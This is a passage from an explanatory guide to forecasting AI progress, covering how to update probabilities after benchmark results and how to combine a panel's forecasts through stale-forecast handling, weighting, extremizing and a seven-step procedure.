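Newer results count against the simple sigmoid. Such a curve is at half its final height when growth starts to slow, so horizons could at most double after June 2025. Ho and colleagues' formula gives GPT-5, released that August, a horizon of about three hours, which would put the ceiling at six hours or less. METR's usual method gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. The evidence isn't decisive, because METR's interval starts at 5 hours and METR doesn't trust the figure.

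Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for basic language models and one for training them to reason step by step. The first sigmoid levelled off in late 2024, just as the second began rising quickly, so total progress still looked exponential. This model's forecasts stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flatten. Results from before that date are weak evidence for choosing between the two forecasts, because both predicted about the same horizons.

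Both sides think reasoning drove much of the recent progress. They differ on whether another breakthrough will take over when the gains from reasoning level off. Anyone who extends METR's trend implicitly assumes that one will, as has happened before, while Ge and colleagues don't take that for granted. They say continued exponential growth is plausible and present their own model as an alternative that deserves equal attention.

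### The arithmetic of doubt

A forecaster can include her doubts about a score in the calculation. In the earlier example, she trusted a high score and raised her estimate from 30% to 56%, because she thought a score that high had a 60% chance of occurring if the claim was true and a 20% chance if it was false.

Now suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the score is an artefact, meaning that it comes from a faulty test, a favourable harness or something similar. An artefact would look like a high score half the time, whether or not the claim is true. The chances of a high score become

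If true: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58

If false: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26.

The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2.2, and her forecast should rise to 49%.

The high score should also raise her probability that the result is an artefact from 20% to 28%, because she thinks artefacts produce high scores 50% of the time and genuine results only 32% of the time. If another group repeats the test and rules out an artefact, she should raise her forecast to 56%, but she should return it to 30% if the group finds that the score was an artefact.

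Doubt matters most when the result would otherwise be very strong evidence. The next table compares her example with a result that would have only a 3% chance of occurring if the claim were false.

| Chance of an artefact | Forecast if genuine scores have a ratio of 3 | Forecast if genuine scores have a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 90% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% | 47% |

If there is a 20% chance that the score is an artefact, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 4.7. Even an impressive score can't be much stronger evidence than the test's reliability allows. Checking the harness and the answer key can therefore be more useful than getting a second impressive score on the same test.

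### Expected results and repeated results

A result that everyone expected should change forecasts very little. Suppose the forecaster gives her claim a 30% chance of being true. She thinks a new system has a 98% chance of beating the old record if the claim is true and a 94% chance if it is false, because nearly every new system beats the record. If the system beats the record, she should raise her estimate to 31%. If it doesn't, she should lower it to 12.5%. A launch that never happens should also change her estimate more than an expected success does, even if the success is in the news for a week.

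Companies usually publish several scores for a new system at once. These scores aren't independent, because a strong system will do well on most tests, so forecasters can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios. The one-number index predicts scores well, which suggests that general strength is a large common factor in them.

For example, suppose a strong system has a 90% chance of a high score on each test and a weak one has a 10% chance. Suppose also that the new system has a 62.5% chance of being strong if the claim is true and a 12.5% chance if it is false. The probability of a single high score is then the same as before, 60% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false.

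| High scores for one system | Forecast if the scores were independent | Forecast if they share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 56% | 56% |
| Two | 79% | 67% |
| Three | 92% | 68% |

The second score helps to confirm that the system is strong. Further scores of the same kind would add almost nothing, because even certainty that the system was strong would bring her estimate only to 68%. If all the scores came from one harness that inflated them, even the second would add less than it does in the table.

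### Deciding before the release

Once a result is out, a forecaster can justify almost any revision to herself. She can prevent this by making conditional forecasts, which state before the result is known what she will believe after each possible outcome. In the running example, she would write down 56% for a high score and 18% for a low one.

Writing both forecasts down also exposes inconsistencies, because their average, weighted by the chance of each score, must equal her current 30%. If she had written 56% and 25%, the weighted average would be 35%, and she would have to change one of them or her current forecast.

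The condition has to be exact. Astra would have met the condition "an AI system scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-3" with one harness but not with the other, so the forecaster should name the harness, the version of the test and the scoring rule, and give a separate forecast for any set-up she would interpret differently. If she later learns something her condition didn't cover, such as a fault in the answer key, she can depart from her plan, but she should record why.

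*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends that governments set triggers in advance for reconsidering their plans. One of its examples is an AI system that completes multiweek software projects on its own. The scoring problem applies here too, because METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol range from under two working days to almost seven 40-hour weeks, so officials could claim either that the trigger had been met or that it hadn't. Unlike a conditional forecast, a trigger also doesn't show officials how much to revise their expectations.

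Forecasters also need to check whether the condition has already been met. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biosecurity study, experts expected a test result to be years away when it had already occurred. For example, a hypothetical expert might put the yearly risk of some disaster at 4% if AI passes a certain test and at 1% if it doesn't. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has passed, her overall forecast is 1.3%. If she learns that it has passed, she should raise her forecast to 4%, even though her view of how dangerous such a system would be hasn't changed.

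Her 4% could still be wrong. Someone who misjudged how soon AI would pass the test may also misjudge what passing it means, and it will be a long time before anyone can score a forecast of a rare disaster. A higher forecast after a test result also doesn't mean that the tested skill causes the danger, since she may be treating the result as a sign that AI is improving in general.

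## How to combine a panel's forecasts after a benchmark result

After a benchmark result comes out, some panel members revise their forecasts within days, while others take weeks or never return to the question. An organiser who wants one current forecast from the group has to decide what to do with stale forecasts, meaning those that members made before the result and haven't reviewed since. This can happen within a single survey. LEAP's spring 2026 survey was still open when METR added Mythos to its chart, so panelists who had already answered did so without that result.

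### Five members, two of them out of date

Suppose a panel of five people estimates the probability that AI will reach some milestone by 2030. Before a new benchmark result, the members gave 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 45%, an average of 33%. A week after the result, the last three have raised their estimates to 50%, 55% and 60%, and the first two haven't replied.

| How the organiser combines the forecasts | Result | When this is right |
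|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 42% | The two silent members think the result changes nothing |
| Median of all five | 50% | Both silent members would stay at or below 50% |
| Mean of the three new forecasts | 55% | The silent members would end up, on average, where the others did |
| Mean after adjusting the two old forecasts | 47% | The silent members would interpret the result as the others did |

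The first and third rows give the mean the panel would reach if everyone replied, and the second gives its median. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, used data from the Good Judgment Project and assumed that people who didn't update still believed their last forecast. That assumption would make 42% the right mean here. But a member may also be silent because she is on holiday. An organiser can tell the difference only by letting members confirm a forecast and recording when they do.

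The median depends less than the mean on how low the old forecasts are, but it can jump when one more person revises their forecast. The five forecasts were 20%, 25%, 35%, 55% and 60% before the member at 35% moved to 50%. Her revision raised the median by 15 points and the mean by only three.

Averaging only the new forecasts exaggerates the change in opinion. The panel's mean appears to rise 22 points, from 33% to 55%, although nobody moved more than 15. The other seven points come from leaving out the two members whose original forecasts were lowest. People who reply quickly may also follow AI more closely or be more impressed by benchmarks, so they could be more accurate than the other members and still be unrepresentative of the panel.

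For the last row, the organiser estimates what the silent members would have said. The three members who revised treated the result as about 1.8 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Applying that likelihood ratio to the silent members' earlier forecasts of 20% and 25% raises them to 31% and 38%, and the mean of all five forecasts becomes 47%. If the silent members doubt the benchmark, their ratio should be closer to 1 and the mean closer to 42%.

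Old forecasts can also go out of date without any news, because less time remains for the event to happen. Irvine and Regan proposed adjusting them automatically, since most people don't properly account for passing time. But an encouraging benchmark result may justify raising the probability, so adjusting only for time could make an old AI forecast worse.

### Fresh forecasts or a larger crowd

*The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) discusses how to balance the recency of forecasts against the size of the crowd. Dropping old forecasts removes outdated opinions but leaves fewer people whose errors can cancel out.

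The right balance depends on the size of the panel. Suppose each forecast has a random error of typical size σ, and the stale ones are also too low by b on average. If n of the panel's N forecasts are fresh, dropping the rest makes the mean more accurate when

b > σ × √(N ÷ [n(N − n)]).

If the typical error is 15 points, the panel of five should drop its two stale forecasts if they are more than about 14 points too low. A panel of 300 with 180 fresh forecasts should drop the other 120 if they are more than about two points too low. The formula assumes that members who update quickly and those who update slowly would agree on average once everyone had updated. For a large panel, that assumption is a bigger concern than having fewer forecasts to average.

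Organisers can also reduce the weight of old forecasts gradually. Exponential decay reduces the weight by the same proportion for each step back in time. Another common rule keeps only the newest 20% of forecasts. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) compared both rules with a method that looks for change points, which are sudden shifts in the crowd's opinion.

One method is to weight each forecast by the probability that it came after the latest shift in opinion. This involves taking each moment when the forecasts might have shifted, sorting the forecasts before and after it into five ranges of 20 percentage points, and calculating how probable it is that the latest shift happened then. On the question of whether Donald Trump would be US president in 2019, opinion seemed to shift in early August 2017. By October, forecasts from after the shift had weights of 0.8 to 1, while earlier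 ones had weights below 0.25.

The researchers tested the methods on 650 Metaculus questions about many subjects, with an average of 893 forecasts per question. The Brier scores in the table are twice those they reported, to match the scale used elsewhere in these comparisons.

| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of all forecasts | 0.286 |
| Median of the newest 20% | 0.286 |
| Median with exponential decay | 0.302 |
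| Median with change-point weights | 0.274 |

The change-point method improved on the plain median by about 4%, but the simpler recency rules didn't help. Exponential decay probably did badly because it gave most forecasts too little weight. Each forecast got 10% less weight than the one after it, so combining 893 forecasts cancelled errors only about as well as combining 19 equally weighted ones.

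An organiser reacting to a benchmark result already knows when opinion may have shifted, so she only has to judge whether the result matters. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that it does, she can give the new forecasts a weight of 1 and the old ones a weight of 0.2. With these weights, the five members' forecasts have a mean of 51% and a median of 55%.

In some of Hassoun and colleagues' examples, the crowd moved the wrong way and the method followed it. The Metaculus data also didn't identify individuals, so the method could count the arrival of many enthusiastic newcomers as existing forecasters changing their minds. A panel can avoid that error by tracking each member's forecasts.

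### Weighting people by their records

Researchers at the Good Judgment Project combined recency weighting, accuracy weighting and recalibration in an experiment. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports that more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The project randomly assigned them to prediction markets or to polls, where they gave probabilities individually or in teams.

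Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But the team polls beat the markets after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the combined forecast. The polls' advantage was greatest at the start of long questions. The comparison left out superforecasters, so they can't explain the result, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

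*Research summary prediction polling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the project's algorithm improved accuracy by 35% over an unweighted average. The figure is second-hand, and it covers the whole algorithm, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using forecasters' track records.

Satopää and colleagues tested one version of these weights:

Weight ∝ accuracy^a × updating^c,

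where a and c are between 0 and 1. Accuracy is 1 minus half the person's average Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale, and updating compares how often she revises with the most frequent reviser. A newcomer gets an accuracy of 0.75, the same as someone who always says 50%. Someone with an excellent accuracy of 0.90 can therefore get at most 1.2 times a newcomer's weight if they revise equally often. But someone who revises a quarter as often as the most frequent reviser can lose up to three-quarters of her weight. In this scheme, differences in diligence can matter much more than differences in past accuracy.

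An organiser could consult only the best forecasters. In the Good Judgment Project's final season, Atanasov and colleagues found that small groups of superforecasters were more accurate than crowds three times as large, both in markets and in team polls. Selecting superforecasters improved accuracy far more than choosing between markets and polls did.

Choosing the best forecasters worked less well on Metaculus. A Metaculus employee examined up to 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each, and picked the 5 to 30 people with the best reputation scores before each question opened. No group clearly beat the full crowd. The top five did worse than the remaining forecasters combined, and larger groups reliably beat the remaining forecasters only on questions with fewer than 200 participants. Metaculus's own algorithm usually did better than the full crowd. It includes everyone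 but gives more weight to people with better records, and it also extremizes, which means moving the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

The two findings may conflict because the selection methods were so different. The Good Judgment Project chose the top 2% of its forecasters after a season of more than 100 questions, then had them forecast new questions. Metaculus's reputation score partly reflects participation, and nobody asked its best forecasters to keep their answers current. A group of ten can easily leave its forecasts unchanged for months, while a crowd of hundreds nearly always includes someone who has just submitted one. The full crowd may therefore have done better partly because its forecasts were more recent.

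When outcomes are years away, an organiser can't measure accuracy directly. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe proxy scores, which rate each person by how close her forecast is to the group's combined forecast. These scores could mislead soon after a surprising result. In the panel of five, the combined forecast is 42%. A member who hasn't responded to the result and still forecasts 25% is 17 points away, so she gets a better proxy score than a member who has moved to 60% and is 18 points away.

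### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues also examined why combining forecasts improves accuracy. They divide a forecaster's errors into bias, noise and missing information. Bias is a consistent tendency to overestimate or underestimate the probability of change. Noise is random variation in her judgment. Information is missing because she knows only some of the influences on the event.

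In their model, the event happens if the sum of all the influences on it, Z*, is above zero. The forecaster works from her own sum, Z, which includes some of those influences and some irrelevant ones. Then

Bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

Information = covariance of Z and Z*

Noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

On yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project that stayed open for at most 180 days, averaging forecasts helped almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people forecasting 30 days ahead, the reduction in noise improved the expected Brier score by about 0.14 on the 0-to-2 scale. Averaging also increased bias and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.04.

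One reason for the extra bias is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors in forecasts near either end pull the average toward 50%. The researchers recommend averaging probits instead. A probit is the point on a bell curve that has the stated probability below it. For forecasts of 90% and 99%, the ordinary average is 94.5%, while averaging their probits and converting back gives 96.4%. For the five-member panel, the two methods give almost the same answer, 42% and 41%.

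Averaging works best when people disagree because of noise. Satopää and colleagues think this is true of superforecasters, who already knew most of the public information. For that group, the more complex methods the researchers tested did no better than averaging, except shortly before questions resolved. But in the panel of five, the gap between 25% and 50% may exist because only one of the two members has seen the benchmark result. If the organiser averages their forecasts, she treats missing information as noise. It would be better to show the result to the member who hasn't seen it and ask her again.

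### Why economists' averages move too little

Economists measure whether forecasters respond enough to news by checking if their revisions predict their later errors:

Outcome − new forecast = constant + β × revision.

If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so forecasters revised too little. If β is negative, they revised too much.

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) applied this test to surveys of professional forecasters and others, and found signs almost everywhere that average forecasts respond too slowly. Their earlier paper, *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, estimated that half of the average forecast's error disappears six months to a year after an economic shock.

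We can be more confident that economists' average forecasts react too slowly to news than that individual economists overreact. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically overreacted while their average underreacted. Baley and Turen (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, also found individual overreaction, even after allowing for the public information in the average forecast. But Fuhrer examined individual answers to three surveys, two of professional forecasters and one of consumers, and concluded that people significantly underreact.

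An average can be slow simply because some people haven't replied. If a share s of the panel hasn't updated, and everyone else has moved by the right amount, then

β = s ÷ (1 − s).

In the panel of five, s is 0.4 and β is 0.67. Three members moved 15 points, but the average rose only nine, from 33% to 42%. If the other two had also moved 15 points, the average would have risen another six points, which is 0.67 times nine.

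The average can also move too little even when everyone has replied, if each person has different information. For example, all the members might forecast a benchmark score of 50%. Each then gets a private estimate as reliable as her original forecast, so she should move halfway toward it. If the true score is 60%, the private estimates in a large panel will average close to 60%, because their errors cancel, but the average forecast will reach only 55%. If everyone overreacts and moves 70% of the way, the average will reach 57%, which is still too low. Bordalo and colleagues explain their findings with a model of this kind, in which people have different information and overreact to it.

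When every panel member has seen the same benchmark result, averaging their forecasts doesn't cancel the error in that result. Suppose they all forecast 50%, then read a published estimate of 60% that is as reliable as their original forecasts. The right forecast is now 55%, both for each member and for the group. If everyone moves 70% of the way to the published estimate, the average will be 57%, which is too high. The average can therefore overreact to a benchmark result when every member has updated, even though economists' averages usually underreact to economic news.

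### When to extremize

Extremizing means moving a combined forecast away from 50% because the members each hold only part of the evidence. One way to do it is to raise the odds to a power greater than 1:

Extremized odds = (combined odds)^k.

With k = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

Suppose two forecasters both start at 30%, and each sees an encouraging score with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Both move to 39%. If they saw different, independent scores, someone who saw both would say 49%, so the average of 39% is too cautious. If they saw the same score, 39% is already right and the organiser shouldn't extremize it.

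Even when the scores are independent, the organiser should move the combined forecast away from the 30% at which both forecasters started, not away from 50%. Moving it away from 50% with k = 2 would lower it from 39% to 29%, even though all the evidence was encouraging. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that extremizing can worsen calibration when forecasters share a biased starting point. Its method estimates that starting point by asking each forecaster to predict the others' average forecast. If the organiser has kept the panel's old forecasts, they already provide a good estimate of it.

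Extremizing also makes stale forecasts a bigger problem. With k = 2, the mean of all five members falls from 42% to 34%, while the mean of the three new forecasts rises from 55% to 60%, so the gap between the two means grows from 13 points to 26.

Satopää and colleagues used a more flexible method called recalibration:

Final forecast = Φ(u + v × average probit),

where Φ turns a probit back into a probability. The number u shifts all the forecasts up or down, and v makes them more or less extreme. The researchers estimated both from past questions. For people who had worked alone, recalibration by itself did about as well as combining it with recency and accuracy weights. But it sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before a question closed, probably because it mistook chance patterns in the past data for real ones.

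Results from forecasting teams support extremizing less when people share information. One method assumes some disagreement comes from different information and usually makes the combined forecast more extreme. It did worse than averaging probits when nearly everyone in the crowd belonged to the same team. The evidence comes from geopolitics, but the same logic applies when everyone on an AI panel has read the same benchmark result. Members who have tested the new system themselves may still have useful private information, so a little extremizing could sometimes be justified.

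### Should geopolitical records count on AI questions?

Superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions, and their results on AI in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were weaker. Weights based on geopolitical accuracy may therefore not work for AI forecasts.

The organiser would need to know how strongly accuracy on geopolitics predicts accuracy on AI, and there seems to be no published estimate. If the correlation were 0.2, someone two standard deviations above average on geopolitics would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average on AI. Based on results from geopolitical tournaments, the same person would be expected to be 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations above average on later geopolitical questions.

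Giving some members much more weight could also hide the panel's response to a result. If the two silent members are superforecasters and the organiser counts each of them three times, the mean falls from 42% to 33%, which was the panel's average before the result, even though three of the five members revised their forecasts sharply upward.

Recalibrating from geopolitical questions may cause a similar problem. Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions ended with the status quo, so an organiser who estimated u from them might push down forecasts of rapid AI progress. Past AI questions would be a better basis, but the organiser would still need to separate them by type, because Metaculus forecasters erred in opposite directions on benchmarks and computing power.

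Until a panel forecasting AI progress has its own track record, roughly equal weights are the safest choice. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that predicting forecasters' accuracy from their past performance and psychological tests was useful for weighting their forecasts on new questions. That evidence comes from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which covered geopolitics, so the panel should check whether any weights it adopts improve its forecasts.

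### AI systems that revise as they search

Organisers may also want to add AI systems to the panel. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, built systems that pause while searching the web to write down their current probability, the evidence so far and what to look for next. The systems' forecasts generally improved from the first note to the last.

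On 126 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, the best AI system had a Brier score of 0.294 on the 0-to-2 scale. The market's prices did better, at 0.268. The systems revised mainly because they found more evidence rather than in response to a surprise, and the test didn't focus on AI progress. The results therefore don't show that an AI system would revise well after a benchmark result. A panel could use one to collect evidence, but if every member relied on its summary, they would all share its mistakes.

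### A procedure for the panel

Researchers have tested parts of the following procedure, mostly outside AI, but no one seems to have tested the whole procedure on a panel forecasting AI progress.

1. Verify the result. The organiser checks the version of the benchmark, the software and the scoring rule, then sends every member the same short description. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra and the errors in FrontierMath show why checking matters. It is an inference that checking first will improve the panel's forecasts. Satopää and colleagues recommend giving people common information before averaging their forecasts, based on what they found in geopolitical teams.

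2. Ask every member again, privately. Everyone gets the same deadline and can either revise or confirm. Anyone who made a conditional forecast sees it again before answering. Karvetski's same-day comparisons on Good Judgment Open suggest that returning to a question helps, although the people who returned had chosen to do so. There is better support for privacy. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites several experiments in which people mistook confidence or talkativeness for expertise.

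3. Share reasons. After everyone has answered, the organiser circulates the main arguments without names. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, describes an experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. They first estimated facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower alone, then discussed half the questions in groups of five. Combining the answers from a few discussions beat the average of the large crowd. But those questions had known answers, and four months of argument in the 2022 tournament barely changed people's views on AI risk. Circulating reasons without the group's average is an inference from the evidence that seeing others agree can discourage revision.

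4. Ask once more. Members again answer privately. Rowe's Delphi experiment suggests that another round can help even without feedback. Using exactly two rounds after a benchmark result is a practical choice that rests on inference.

5. Combine the latest forecasts. A reasonable default is to average probits with equal weights, without extremizing for evidence that everyone has seen. The support for this comes from superforecasters and teams in geopolitics, so applying it to AI is an inference. If the two silent members now answer 25% and 30%, the ordinary mean is 44% and the average of the probits is 43%, and nobody has to guess what their silence meant. If some members still don't reply, the organiser can adjust their old forecasts by the others' typical likelihood ratio, but that also rests on inference. She should publish the result both with and without those adjusted forecasts.

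6. Keep the old forecasts. Without them, the organiser can't tell a change of mind from a change in who replied, or find out where members started. This follows from the arithmetic and doesn't need an experiment. Li's model of reputation gives another reason to record answers beforehand.

7. Score both rounds. When the question closes, the organiser scores each member's old forecast, her private revision and her final answer. Comparing the first two shows whether she responded well to the result, and comparing the last two shows whether the shared reasons helped. It is an inference that weights based on these scores will improve later AI forecasts. The organiser should wait for several unrelated surprises before relying on them, because one benchmark result can make the same people look good on dozens of questions.
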